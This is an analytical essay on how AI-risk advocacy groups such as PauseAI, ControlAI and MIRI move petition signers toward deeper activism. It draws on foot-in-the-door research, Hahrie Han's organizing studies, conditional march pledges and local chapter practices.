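Once an American has sent a letter to Congress through ControlAI, the group has to decide what to ask for next. Campaigners plan these requests as an engagement ladder, a series of asks that runs from easy to demanding. A typical ladder starts with signing a petition, then moves to writing to a lawmaker, attending a meeting, helping to run one and finally leading a group. Campaigners assume that each step prepares people for the next. If they are wrong, the ladder is only a slow way to find the supporters who were already keen.

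### Two ladders

PauseAI publishes its ladder as a six-step "member journey":

1. Someone hears about PauseAI, perhaps from a podcast or a newspaper.
2. They visit the website, where PauseAI uses every page to steer readers towards joining.
3. They join by filling in a form about where they live and how they could help.
4. A volunteer from the onboarding team contacts them and suggests vacancies.
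5. If they are willing to give time and sign an agreement, they formally become a volunteer and can have a PauseAI email address.
6. They join a team.

The first three steps take no more skill than signing a petition, and PauseAI does the fourth itself. Nearly all the difficulty is in the last two, when someone who has read a few web pages takes on a job and has to learn it. Newcomers have no intermediate task between the form and the volunteer agreement, so a single conversation with the onboarding team has to get them from one to the other.

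PauseAI does offer smaller tasks, but outside the journey. *Take action* lists handing out flyers, buying merchandise, protesting and lobbying in no ranked order, with following PauseAI on social media last. *Get Involved*, a preview of a redesigned page, sorts PauseAI's asks by the time they take. Someone with five minutes can sign petitions, and someone with an hour can write to a representative or talk to a friend. With a few hours they can phone legislators' offices, and with a day they can attend or organise an event. People who want to go "all in" can build a chapter or apply for a stipend.

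Sorting asks by time is convenient, but time is a poor measure of difficulty. Phoning a legislator's office may take five minutes, yet it frightens people who would happily spend an evening reading about AI. The preview also lists the welcome call for newcomers under "multiple days", a level above organising a protest, although newcomers only need to turn up and listen.

ControlAI's ladder is shorter. In January 2026, its *How You Can Help* page offered visitors a way to email, write to or phone their lawmakers in one to three minutes. It also recommended Microcommit to anyone who could spare five minutes a week for a small task. Writing to a lawmaker is still the main request on ControlAI's newer home page, *Superintelligent AI*.

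Most of these actions repeat the same easy act, since sending a second email takes no new skill. The phone call takes more, because the caller has to speak to a stranger and may have to answer a question. Microcommit can build a habit, and someone who does a task every Tuesday will probably read a larger request. But a five-minute task leaves little room for learning to do anything hard. The ladder does bring in messages. By June 2026, ControlAI had counted more than 195,000 to elected officials, up from 160,000 in January. The ladder suits a group whose staff do the persuading in person, but it doesn't prepare supporters to run anything.

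### Why a small yes might lead to a larger one

The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory proposes that people work out what they believe partly by watching what they do. Someone who has written one letter may therefore start to think of themselves as a person who acts on AI. People also like to be consistent, so after agreeing to one request they find it awkward to refuse the next. Practice makes hard tasks easier, and a success, such as a thoughtful reply from a senator's office, can give people a sense of efficacy, the belief that they can act and that it makes a difference.

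If self-perception leads people from small acts to larger ones, almost any freely chosen act can be the first rung of the ladder. If practice does, the small act has to resemble the large one, so clicking "send" 300 times would not prepare someone to chair a meeting.

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported the classic experiments in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). In the first, they phoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about household soaps. Three days later they made a much larger request, to let five or six men spend two hours going through the woman's cupboards and classifying everything in them. Of the women who had received the first call, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who heard only the large request. The 53% includes everyone first approached, even the third or so who refused to discuss soap, so the experiment wasn't simply comparing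 cooperative people with everybody else.

The second experiment is closer to an AI petition. Researchers went door to door asking people to display a small sign or sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, someone else asked them to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Among people who had received no earlier request, 17% agreed. Among those asked to sign a petition, 48% agreed if it was about safe driving and 47% if it was about California's beauty. The small safe-driving sign raised agreement to 76%. Because even a petition on another subject raised agreement, Freedman and Fraser suggested that signing changes how people see themselves more than what they think about road safety.

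Each group had only about 20 to 25 people, and later researchers found much smaller effects. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983), a review by Arthur Beaman and colleagues, found that nearly half the studies showed no effect or one in the wrong direction. James Dillard, John Hunter and Michael Burgoon (1984) put the correlation between receiving a small request first and agreeing to the large one at about 0.17, even under favourable conditions. In the first Palo Alto experiment it was about 0.32. A correlation of 0.17 would raise agreement from the 22% who agreed without a small request first to about 37%, and a correlation of 0.1 would raise it to about 31%.

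*The Foot-in-the-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) reviews when agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. The effect is stronger when people actually carry out the small request, when it takes more than minimal effort, when someone tells them how helpful they have been, and when the large request continues the small one. The effect shrinks or disappears when people receive money for the first act or learn that few others agreed to it. It can reverse if the same person makes the second request straight after the first, perhaps because people feel they have done their share.

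That last finding counts against asking for something large on the thank-you page, where the same group makes a second request within seconds. Burger's review suggests making only a small request there and saving the large one for later, ideally with somebody else making it.

Public first steps carry a further risk. In *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza found that people who gave token support in public were less likely to offer real help later than those who gave it privately, apparently because the public gesture had already satisfied their wish to look good.

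*Persistent Political Engagement* (Leonardo Bursztyn, Davide Cantoni and colleagues, 2021) tested whether attending one protest leads people to attend another. The researchers paid randomly chosen university students in Hong Kong to help count the crowd at a pro-democracy march in 2017. These students were more likely to march again the next year, but only if enough of their fellow students had also received the offer. So a first step can cause a second. The effect seems to have worked through the people they marched with, though, and someone who emails a senator alone has no such company.

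### Asking for something large at once

Some organizers think ladders waste people's willingness to help. Becky Bond and Zack Exley, who worked on Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign, argue in *Rules for Revolutionaries* (2016) that many people are waiting to be asked to do something big to win something big. Trivial requests bore them and suggest the campaign isn't serious. On this view, a programmer worried about extinction who gets three requests to share a petition will conclude that the group has nothing useful to offer.

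The Sanders campaign put this into practice at mass meetings it called barnstorms. Staff explained the plan and asked who would host a phone bank, an event where volunteers gather to call voters. Those who agreed came to the front and announced a time and place, and the rest of the audience signed up with one of them before going home. A newcomer could go from a first meeting to running an event within a week. Volunteers made about 75 million calls.

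The calls show that large asks can work on a huge scale when a campaign has a famous candidate, an election date and a task that newcomers can learn in an evening. Bond and Exley had no comparison group that started with small asks and moved up to larger ones. People who attend a barnstorm have also already shown up in person, which most petition signers never do, and AI groups have no election day to set a deadline.

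PauseAI's approach is closer to Bond and Exley's than its six steps suggest. Its principles include making "big asks" and giving up some control, because it believes people are more likely to act when they feel in charge. It may therefore have left out the middle rung deliberately.

Making a large request first can also make people more likely to agree to a smaller one. In a 1975 study, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. Everyone refused. The researchers then asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for one afternoon, and half agreed, compared with 17% of students who heard only the zoo request. The usual explanation is that when someone makes a concession, people feel they should make one too. This technique, known as door-in-the-face, works best when the same person makes the smaller request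 immediately, whereas a ladder works better with a delay or a new person. Alexandre Pascual and Nicolas Guéguen (2005) pooled experiments on both techniques and found that they worked about equally well.

A campaign can easily conclude that its ladder works when it doesn't. Suppose a group emails 10,000 signers a second petition and 600 sign it. It invites those 600 to a meeting, and 30 (5%) come. If it had invited all 10,000 directly, 0.3% might have come, which is also 30 people. The second petition may only have identified people who would have come anyway, even though the ladder seems to have raised attendance from 0.3% to 5%.

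To find out, a group would have to split its new signers at random into three sets. The first would climb a ladder, with a second petition in the first week, a letter in the third and an invitation to host a meeting in the eighth. The second would get the invitation to host immediately. The third would too, with the letter as a fallback for anyone who declined. After six months, the group would count the people in each set who had hosted or led anything, as a share of everyone assigned to it, including those who had unsubscribed. If the ladder develops people, the first set should have the highest share. If Bond and Exley are right, the sets invited immediately should have higher shares.

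Such a test needs a long list of signers. If 0.5% of one set host a meeting and 1% of another do, the organization needs about 4,700 people in each set to detect the difference reliably, or 14,000 in all. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute have enough signers, but neither has published a test like this. A smaller organization could pool its signers with others or measure a more common outcome, such as attending a meeting.

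### Asking signers to collect signatures

American women who opposed slavery in the 1830s could not vote, but they could petition, and thousands went from house to house asking others to sign. In *When Canvassers Became Activists* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and Colin Moore studied more than 8,500 antislavery petitions sent to Congress between 1833 and 1845. They found that women gathered at least 50% more signatures than men who carried the same request in the same places.

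Carpenter and Moore argue that canvassing, rather than signing, prepared women for later activism. A canvasser had to plan a route, knock on strangers' doors, explain the cause, answer objections and come back with names. She also learned who in town was sympathetic and got to know other canvassers. Several pivotal signers of the 1848 Seneca Falls declaration on women's rights had canvassed against slavery. In a separate sample of post-Civil War activists, women were four times as likely as men to have been identifiable antislavery canvassers.

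These findings fit the argument but don't prove it. Women willing to knock on strangers' doors in 1837 might have become activists anyway. Comparing female activists with male ones doesn't fully address this, since men had other ways into politics, such as parties and public office. The best test would compare the later activism of canvassers with that of otherwise similar women who only signed, and neither finding is based on that comparison.

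Even so, the study suggests that asking signers to collect signatures is an unusually good rung for an AI campaign. Signers understand the task because it is close to what they have already done, but it takes skills that signing does not. Someone who asks colleagues to sign a statement about superintelligence will soon hear that AI can't even count letters, that China will build it anyway, or that it's all hype to raise share prices, and will have to find answers that persuade them.

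Suppose a group asks 1,000 signers to collect ten signatures each from people in their own district, and 2% do it. Those 20 people bring in 200 signatures, nearly four times the 53 or so that a share button might produce. If one in three people they ask signs, they will have had about 600 conversations. The group will also know whom to phone first, because someone who returns a full sheet has shown more commitment than someone who clicked a link. That is useful even if canvassing doesn't make anyone more committed and only reveals who already was.

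Practical problems could spoil this. Handwritten email addresses are often illegible, and each new signer has to agree separately to receive emails. A volunteer who gets three refusals in a row may quietly give up, so the group should suggest starting with friends and check in after a few days. Emailing volunteers a link to forward would be easier, but it would remove the conversations, and the canvassers learned mostly from those.

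### Pledging to march if others do

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied advanced AI for more than two decades, wants an international pause on its development. MIRI asks people who want to help to contact their representatives, then to pledge to march in Washington. The pledge takes effect only if 100,000 people make it. If that happens, MIRI aims to give at least a month's notice of the date, barring an emergency.

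MIRI's reason for the condition is that a large march can be powerful but a small one can send the wrong message. It explains this in *March to Stop Superintelligence*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI leaders. At the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged and 1,896 had signed up for notifications.

The condition addresses a problem that Mark Granovetter described in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Suppose each of 100 people in a square will join a riot once enough others have. One needs nobody else, the next needs one other person, the next two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 riot. But if the second person needs two others instead of one, the first riots alone. Two crowds that are almost equally willing to riot can therefore behave very differently. A conditional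 pledge lets people who would march only in a crowd of 100,000 commit themselves when few others have, without the risk of marching almost alone.

The conditional pledge doesn't remove the suspicion that the march will never happen. Raemon, who designed the pledge page, raised this problem in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, a forum post written when 711 people had pledged. Raemon hoped to pass 1,000, the smallest number at which readers might think the march possible and begin to join in greater numbers. The count did pass 1,000, but that was about 1% of the target, and it would have had to double six or seven more times.

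Commenters on the post also disagreed about whether to build up gradually or start with the large ask, this time for whole crowds rather than individual supporters. One proposed a march of 10,000 in San Francisco first, arguing that people who see a successful rally are more willing to attend the next. Their example was Moscow in 2011, where a rally against electoral fraud drew 50,000 to 100,000 people and a second drew 100,000 to 200,000. Raemon replied that the Moscow protests had started out far larger, that recruiting 10,000 strangers would take about as much work as recruiting 100,000, and that famous supporters would grant a major favour only once. Raemon would gladly attend one march but felt tired at the thought of several.

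PauseAI's march of 300 would count as a failure by MIRI's standard, but its participants spent a day together and then took part in a citizens' assembly. People who have pledged to march in Washington have nothing to do until the other 99,000 sign up. In the meantime, MIRI could ask each of them to find three more people or to organise transport from their own city. The march also has no date, so some pledgers will be busy on the day. One commenter said that even with 30 days' notice, attending would be feasible on fewer than half of all days. If half of the 100,000 pledgers came, 50,000 people would march.

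### Recruiting others as the first step

In November, Katja Grace (2026) proposed Firebell in *Memo*, a group whose members would start recruiting as soon as they joined. People would join by endorsing a short statement, still to be written, that AI poses a dire threat to humanity and that this is an emergency. They would then "make noise" by spreading the word and bringing in more members. Grace suggests dinners, conversations at Thanksgiving, letters to friends, approaches to politicians, and ringing actual bells, either across a city at eight every evening or outside AI companies when they take a dangerous step. Members would discuss these ideas in a private forum, vote on them and add their own.

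Whether such a group grows depends mostly on one number. If each member brings in r others on average, and r is less than 1, then N founding members eventually become

N / (1 − r)

The share button in the earlier example had an r of about 0.05, too low to add much. If r is 0.5, a group of 1,000 founding members grows to 2,000, and if r is 0.9, it grows to 10,000. Above 1, the group keeps growing until it runs short of people willing to join. Firebell's early members will probably recruit more easily than later ones, because they can start with friends who are already worried.

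Grace thinks a single statement would keep the message from drifting, and it would make a new member's task unusually clear. The design also partly resembles antislavery canvassing, at least when members recruit at a dinner table. They would learn much less from posting a link to the website.

Grace is also considering leaderboards that show who has recruited the most people. These could encourage the wrong kind of recruiting, because a member with a large online following could add 40 names in an afternoon and outrank someone who had spent a month persuading two sceptical relatives. Prizes might also work like the payments in Burger's review and leave members thinking they joined in for the game. Firebell could instead rank members by how many of their recruits went on to recruit someone else. Firebell is still a proposal, and Grace was still asking readers whether they would join.

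Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) the day after Grace posted the memo. It suggests seven projects for people who can't work on AI risk full-time. The first is to tell friends, family and colleagues candidly about their concerns, and the second is to do the same on social media, repeatedly. The third is to write to, call and visit their elected representatives.

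Wiblin justifies the list by arguing that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't yet treat it as a top priority. Conversation therefore ranks ahead of petitions, because a worried friend can make the subject matter more to someone who already agrees. Conversation also takes more skill. Wiblin recommends noticing which acquaintances are starting to worry, telling them how one's own views have changed and suggesting something specific they could do, which is much of what an organizer does.

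Wiblin tells readers to pick one project and start that week, so the list is a menu rather than a ladder. A menu suits people with different talents, but many will choose whatever is most comfortable. The third project does contain a small ladder, from a letter to a call to a visit, but someone who starts with the letter will have to decide on the visit alone unless a local group offers to go with them.

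## Personal contact and the training of volunteer leaders

A local group can accompany newcomers on that visit only if it has members with the time and knowledge to help them. Some volunteer groups have many such members, while others in similar circumstances have almost none. Hahrie Han set out to explain this difference in her 2014 book *How Organizations Develop Activists*, the source of the distinction between mobilizing and organizing.

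### Six pairs of chapters

Han spent two years comparing chapters of two American national associations, using pseudonyms for both because of confidentiality agreements. People for the Environment involves citizens in environmental campaigns, and the National Association of Doctors recruits doctors and medical students to press for health reform. Han picked three pairs of chapters from each association. The chapters in each pair worked on the same issue in similar places and appealed to similar people, but one got far more people involved. A greener or richer town therefore probably doesn't explain the more active chapter's success.

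*What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups*, a post for effective altruism organizers, reports Han's findings at length. All three busy environmental chapters held social events with a political purpose, such as dinners, happy hours and bike rides, while none of their three quieter counterparts did. Two busy chapters held regular nights when volunteers met to phone other members. At one that Han observed, people spent the first 15 to 30 minutes snacking and talking, and a man who finished his calls early stayed to keep the others company. The quiet chapters mostly gave people work they could do alone, such as writing for the newsletter, posting on Facebook or looking after the website.

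The busy chapters also let volunteers make decisions. They asked people to plan events as well as attend them. In one quiet chapter, by contrast, a staff member gave volunteers detailed instructions "so that it's easy for them". Two busy chapters ran campaign teams with a goal and an end date. Every chapter also had standing committees, where people could drift for months or years.

Han told Good Authority, a political science website, that the most active chapters combined organizing with hard-nosed mobilizing because they needed many activists as well as committed ones. Like the other chapters, they sent online alerts, but they then followed up by phone or in person. By contrast, most of what AI groups ask signers to do is done alone at a screen.

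The sample is only twelve chapters, and Han chose them because some had already succeeded and others hadn't. Much of the evidence is leaders' own accounts of their work. The less engaged chapters held few social events partly because they couldn't get enough people to come, so low engagement may have caused some of the practices that seem to explain it. A new AI chapter that copies the happy hour may also get few people to come.

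### Three experiments on being remembered

Han (2016), in *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism*, reports three field experiments on what Han calls relational context, in which members feel that they have a continuing relationship with the organisation. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) describes how Han worked with a healthcare reform group and randomly assigned its 3,750 members to receive one of three emails asking them to sign a pledge. Of those who got the standard appeal, 3.7% signed. An extra paragraph thanking members for sharing their thoughts in the past raised that to 8.9%, and 11.0% signed when the email quoted their own words from an earlier survey.

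If the sets were equal in size, they produced about 46, 111 and 138 signatures. Most of the gain came from the general acknowledgement. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 111 and 138 about one time in twelve, so the quotations may have added little. A small AI group may therefore need only a record of who has contacted it before.

In another experiment, new members received an email asking each of them to get three other people to sign a petition. Those whose email mentioned that they had just joined were three times as likely to recruit anyone.

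The remaining experiment tested phone calls to people who had already attended an event. Some callers only invited them to the next one. Others first asked what they had thought of the last event, what it had accomplished for them and how the group could improve. According to Magee, 1.4% of people who got the ordinary call came to the next event, compared with 11.0% of those who got the longer conversation. Commons Library's *Hahrie Han on How Relationships Improve Mobilisation* gives the figures as 12.5% and 42%. Magee may be counting everyone on the call list and Commons Library only those who picked up, but then callers would have reached 11% of the first set and 26% of the second, and random assignment should have made those rates similar. In both accounts, the questions at least tripled attendance.

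All three experiments measured a single action soon after the contact, so they can't show whether anyone became a lasting activist. The members also had some history with the group, unlike a stranger who has just signed an AI petition. The Commons Library reviewer, an organizer, worried that groups could use these techniques as tricks to raise response rates without building relationships.

Even simple personal contact seems to work better than email. Goldstein, research director at an arm of the American volunteer group Sister District, reports that calling or texting volunteers raised attendance at events by 177% compared with email alone, or about 28 people for every ten an email would bring. Contacting people again to confirm that they were coming raised attendance by 51% compared with a confirmation email. Sister District was studying its own volunteers, who had already chosen to help.

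### A one-to-one with a signer

In its guide for local organizers, PauseAI recommends using the first meeting with a volunteer to learn why they came, explain what the group is trying to do, and find work that suits them. The volunteer should leave with a clear role and a specific next step.

Ruth, a hospital pharmacist in Columbus, Ohio, signs a petition against superintelligence on her phone. A week later she agrees to a call with Daniel, who runs a local group of nine people.

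Daniel first asks why she signed, and she says she is worried about jobs. When he asks whose, her main worry turns out to be something else. Her hospital has installed software that checks prescriptions, and twice a colleague let a wrong dose through because the software had approved it. She is afraid that people will stop checking. That reason will still matter to her in six months, and Daniel would not have heard it if he had accepted her first answer.

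Some evidence suggests he should not go on to explain that extinction is much worse than a wrong dose. Magee describes two email experiments in which Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline added a paragraph on how climate change threatened readers' own health or food. The warnings made people more concerned but reduced the number who signed a petition by 13% and 15%.

Next, Daniel tells his own story in about two minutes, because a ten-minute story would make the call about him. He drove a bus for 20 years, and his daughter, who works in software, told him at dinner that she couldn't explain how the systems she sells reach their answers. Han's 2009 experiment on personal disclosure took place face to face, so it supports this step better than it supports confessional emails. Research assistants stopped 166 pedestrians and asked them to support an environmental group. When the assistant mentioned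 a childhood lake, 68% donated, compared with 49% when the appeal relied on facts.

Then Daniel offers Ruth a choice. She could phone three other signers nearby, join him at a meeting with her representative's local staff, or organize a lunchtime talk at the hospital about what happens when software makes mistakes. She could also decline all three. If she only wants the newsletter, it is better for both of them to find out now than after a month of unanswered messages. Ruth hates phoning strangers and picks the talk, which Daniel had thought the hardest of the three.

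They agree that Ruth will ask two colleagues by the 14th whether they would come, and ask her manager for a room. A task like "help with outreach" would be useless, because neither of them could tell whether she had done it.

Daniel writes this down and phones on the 13th to see how she is getting on. When he phones again on the 16th, she has the room but has asked only one colleague, who laughed. He asks what she said, what she would say next time, and who else at work has noticed the same problem with the software. Very similar questions raised attendance in Han's phone experiment. Daniel probably won't be tempted to skip the first call, but he could easily drop the follow-ups on a busy evening, and only Ruth would notice.

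So far, Daniel has gained a volunteer. To train Ruth as a leader, he asks her after the talk to listen in on his next one-to-one, then to run one while he listens, and then to run one without him.

### Why people join with someone they know

Daniel is a stranger to Ruth, which puts him at a disadvantage. In *Social Networks and Social Movements* (1980), David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson argued that whether people join a movement depends largely on whether they have a tie to a member and no stronger ties that keep them out. The tie to a member can form during recruitment, so Daniel may still be able to recruit her. Their main exception was the Hare Krishna movement, which recruited mostly strangers in public places. It required members to leave their old lives behind, so it suited people with few outside ties.

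The best-known evidence that personal ties matter comes from Freedom Summer. In 1964, civil rights groups recruited volunteers, most of them white students from the North, to spend the summer in Mississippi, where much of their work was registering Black voters. In the project's first days, members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers. Doug McAdam's *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986) uses application forms to compare 720 people who went with 241 who withdrew after applying.

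About a quarter of the applicants dropped out, although all of them had believed in the cause enough to apply. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work and had more and stronger ties to other participants. McAdam concluded that conviction makes people willing to take part, and that past activism and supportive networks pull them into doing so.

This comparison is unusually good because most studies of recruitment survey only people who have joined. McAdam (2001), in *Beyond Structural Analysis*, points out that such studies miss everyone who knew an activist but did not join. Ties can also discourage people from joining. McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen had proposed that a person joins when someone asks them, the cause fits an identity they care about, the people who sustain that identity approve, and nobody else important to them strongly objects.

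Ruth's case shows how much of this a stranger can do. Daniel can ask her, and he can connect the cause to her pride in being a careful pharmacist. He can't give her the approval of her colleagues, one of whom has already laughed. It would help if he found a second pharmacist or suggested that she bring a friend to the meeting. PauseAI tells organizers that their best volunteers will often be people they already know. It also suggests approaching climate groups and unions, whose members are used to joining organizations, a habit that distinguished the Freedom Summer participants.

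Unlike Freedom Summer volunteers, people who write to a senator about AI don't risk being killed. Personal ties should matter much less for an act that safe, and the 30,000 or more people who have written to lawmakers through ControlAI's website suggest that a web page can be enough. But McAdam was writing about cost as well as risk, and running a local group is safe but takes up evenings for months.

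People also risk embarrassment when they speak up publicly. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Damon Centola, who argues that people take a risky or controversial public stance only after several people they trust have done so, whereas easy actions spread through casual contacts. Personal ties therefore probably matter most when signers move from sending emails to telling their colleagues about AI risk. Nobody has compared AI petition signers who had friends in a campaign with signers who had none.

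### Two hundred applicants a month

PauseAI's onboarding volunteers may offer newcomers a one-to-one as well as the fortnightly welcome call. If each of the 200 or so people who apply every month got a conversation like Ruth's, with a 45-minute one-to-one and two 15-minute follow-up calls, that would take 75 minutes a person, or 250 hours a month. Covering those hours would take 12 to 29 volunteers, each giving two to five hours a week and doing nothing else. Two full-time organizers could do it, but they would have little time left for other work.

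A welcome call for 100 people takes its host an hour, but the host won't learn why any of them came. PauseAI could offer one-to-ones only to people who attend a welcome call. If 60 of the 200 attended, the one-to-ones would take 75 hours, which four to nine volunteers could manage. However, some people who would happily talk to one person will avoid a video call with dozens of strangers.

Da Rui and Fournes want organizers to train other organizers, which they call recursive organizing. A chapter leader teaches others to do the work, and the best of them become leaders themselves. They trace the idea to Ella Baker, who built parts of the American civil rights movement this way. PauseAI also trains volunteers at conferences, but much of the teaching happens in its chapters.

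In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's post, an Australian volunteer described starting without such help. Their first email to a politician took about six hours to write. At the first meeting, the politician's aide said that AI policy wasn't their department and that no constituent had ever raised the subject, and the volunteer left "confused and demoralised". The volunteer's chapter now shares sample emails and compares the replies. An experienced volunteer will also join a newcomer's first meeting or talk it through with them afterwards. This is one person's account, but such help plausibly keeps people from giving up.

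The growth of recursive organizing depends on how many newcomers become trainers. PauseAI asks volunteers who onboard newcomers to serve for at least three months. Someone who gives three and a half hours a week for that long can take about 36 people through the one-to-one and follow-ups. If each volunteer leaves after three months and one of their 36 newcomers joins the team, the team stays the same size. If two join, it doubles every three months, and if only one in 72 does, it halves. These figures leave out the time it takes to train each new volunteer, so the break-even rate is somewhat higher.

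No published figure shows which side of that line PauseAI is on. Da Rui and Fournes say that the organisation has trained several generations of volunteers, but that newcomers arrive faster than it can take them in. Both can be true if the number of trainers is growing, but more slowly than the number of newcomers.

Trainers can also take on too many people. Elizabeth McKenna argues in *Exit, Voice, and the Purple Line*, a talk on organizing, that each leader can hold only a limited number of others to their commitments. In the 2012 Obama campaign, which McKenna and Han studied, 30,000 volunteers led teams that brought in 2.2 million people, or about 73 for each leader. At that ratio, PauseAI would need 33 leaders for a year's applicants. But the Obama campaign had an election date and a large staff, and its volunteers had a familiar job to do.

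### If dangerous AI is close

Some people who accept all this still think it is the wrong thing to do now. They argue that if AI systems humans can't control are a year or two away, a campaign has no time for pharmacists to organize lunchtime talks and should put all its effort into briefing lawmakers and getting supporters to contact them.

PauseAI's reply relies on what Mark and Paul Engler call the "moment of the whirlwind" in *This Is an Uprising* (2016). After a dramatic event, far more people than a movement has ever organized may suddenly want to take part, and politicians may briefly do what they had called impossible. Da Rui and Fournes argue that only a movement built beforehand can use that opportunity.

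The phrase comes from Nicholas von Hoffman, who in 1961 was organizing a Black neighbourhood in Chicago for Saul Alinsky, the best-known advocate of patient community organizing. When Freedom Riders, who had been challenging bus segregation in the South, came to speak, they drew a far bigger crowd than von Hoffman expected. He told Alinsky that they should drop their existing plans and treat this as a mass movement. Soon they were taking busloads of residents to City Hall to register to vote. The story supports both sides. The organizers could hire and fill buses because they already knew the neighbourhood, but they did it by setting slow organizing aside.

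People who think organizing is too slow have to show both that timelines are short and that the same resources would achieve more elsewhere. The second claim is plausible for money, since a salary can pay for either a regional organizer or someone to brief politicians. It is much less plausible for volunteers' time, because a pharmacist with three free hours a week can't use them to work as a professional lobbyist.

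PauseAI's approach depends on three things. An event must alarm the public without itself being the catastrophe. It must happen after organizers have been trained but early enough for governments to act. And those organizers must get more out of the surge of public concern than a good website and a few famous supporters would.

Claude Mythos Preview, the break-in at Hugging Face and the resignation in September all brought new attention to AI risk this year, but none of them produced a mass movement.

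If an onboarding team of 17 can handle 200 applicants a month and doubles every three months, it can handle 400 a month after three months and 3,200 a month after a year. If each trainer only trains a replacement, the team will still be handling 200 a month when 5,000 people apply at once. Fournes is more than 80% confident that with ten times the resources, PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years. Even if that estimate is right, most of the new training could come too late if dangerous AI arrives within a year.

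Training could go faster, however. Ruth might be ready to run a one-to-one meeting after listening to two of them, which would take two weeks. Bernie Sanders's campaign staff got newcomers running phone banks within a week, and an AI group could keep a similar short course ready for a crisis. Leaders trained this way would know less, but PauseAI would need fewer of them in place before a crisis.

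PauseAI's premise that trained organizers make better use of a surge is the least certain of its three. Crowds have often gathered without trained organizers, and Han cites Occupy Wall Street and Tahrir Square as examples of rapid mass participation that left activists uneasy about whether it was achieving anything. PauseAI could find some evidence in its own records. Some chapters had room for newcomers this year and others didn't, so it could compare how many people who applied during September's surge are still active next spring in each kind of chapter. The comparison would be imperfect because chapters with room may also be better run.

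## Local chapters

Local chapters let petition signers meet each other, which an email list does not. PauseAI advises its local organizers to hold full-team meetings of about an hour, anywhere from weekly to monthly. At each meeting, volunteers report what they have been working on and say what they will do before the next one. This encourages people to follow through, because most would rather call their representative's office as promised than admit to the group that they didn't.

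The same guide suggests giving volunteers roles. One person writes to local newspapers and cultivates journalists, another speaks at the meetings of unions and climate groups, and others plan events or deal with lawmakers' offices. The sample table has a column for hours per week, so volunteers know how much time a role takes before they accept it. The guide also lists potlucks and game nights, although it acknowledges that they may have no direct impact. Da Rui and Fournes add that these gatherings are useful because people whose colleagues find AI risk embarrassing need a place where worrying about it is normal.

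Members of a chapter also live near each other, so they may have the same legislators. The guide's sample campaign plan targets one American representative and two senators, and calls for ten articles or letters in local newspapers, 50 phone calls and 50 letters from constituents. Ten members could cover the calls and letters by doing five of each. But a chapter's area rarely matches a congressional district. A group in a large city may have members in four or five districts, with two or three people in each. Districts where nobody worries about AI will have no chapter.

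### How a group starts in Germany

Da Rui and Fournes describe how PauseAI Germany founds local groups. A volunteer offers to lead the group, or the national chapter finds a leader by approaching AI safety groups and effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money). A full-time volunteer who looks after local groups then plans the first event with people in the city, travels there, and helps them hand out flyers and advertise online. After the event, the group joins a monthly call with the other local groups, and the national chapter adds it to a table of performance indicators. The national chapter offers topics and actions for later meetings, but many groups try their own ideas, and other groups copy the ones that work.

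The visitor helps with the tasks that would most frighten a beginner, such as booking a room or handing flyers to strangers for the first time. Within a few weeks, the beginner finds out whether anybody in town will come. One weakness of this routine is that effective altruism groups can produce leaders quickly, but those leaders' friends may all be effective altruists too. Another is that every new group depends on the same travelling volunteer. If each founding takes two weeks of that person's time, at most 26 groups can start in Germany each year, and none can start while the volunteer is ill.

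Local groups are most vulnerable when a leader leaves. Da Rui and Fournes write that in PauseAI's first years, a group could end, and sometimes did, when one or two main volunteers got busy or moved away. They compare the growth of that period to a random walk. They say the national chapter now makes sure that a German group can survive its leader's departure, but they don't explain how or say how many groups have closed.

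PauseAI's guide tells new organizers to find a partner because organizing is easier and more fun with one. A partner also makes a group less likely to lose all its leaders. If each leader has a 30% chance of leaving within a year, and they leave independently, the chance of losing all of them is 30% with one leader, 9% with two and under 3% with three. The real risk with two or more is higher because their departures aren't fully independent. Two flatmates may graduate in the same summer, for example. The calculation also assumes that each leader could run the group alone. The most useful figure in the German table might therefore be the number of people, besides the leader, who have run a meeting in the past three months.

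PauseAI US, the separate American organisation, advertises for volunteer local leaders who know something about AI governance and can give five to ten hours a week. It welcomes anyone from an undergraduate with a few months of campus organizing to an advocate with decades of experience. Students can also apply for a summer internship with similar duties, regular workshops and an end date that suits the academic calendar. Advertising reaches towns where the organisation knows nobody. But knowledge of AI governance helps a leader explain the subject more than it helps them keep people coming to meetings. A group that an intern starts in June may also lose its leader in August, although it can look for a successor early because the end date is known in advance.

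PauseAI sometimes pays volunteers for their time instead. At the end of 2025, it appealed for €21,000 to give at least ten volunteers €175 a month through 2026, saying the money would make the difference between sending a few emails and leading a chapter. The stipend might replace a Saturday shift but isn't enough to live on, and it works out to between €4 and €8 an hour for someone giving five to ten hours a week.

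### What the national groups have done

By June 2026, PauseAI counted more than fifteen national groups. It says a volunteer starts a group by announcing the project on Discord and contacting the global team, which provides an email address, help with materials and sometimes money. The volunteer then makes a logo and flyers, sets up a group chat and recruits. Most groups run entirely on volunteers, and a group on the list may be anything from a staffed organisation to a few people with a chat channel.

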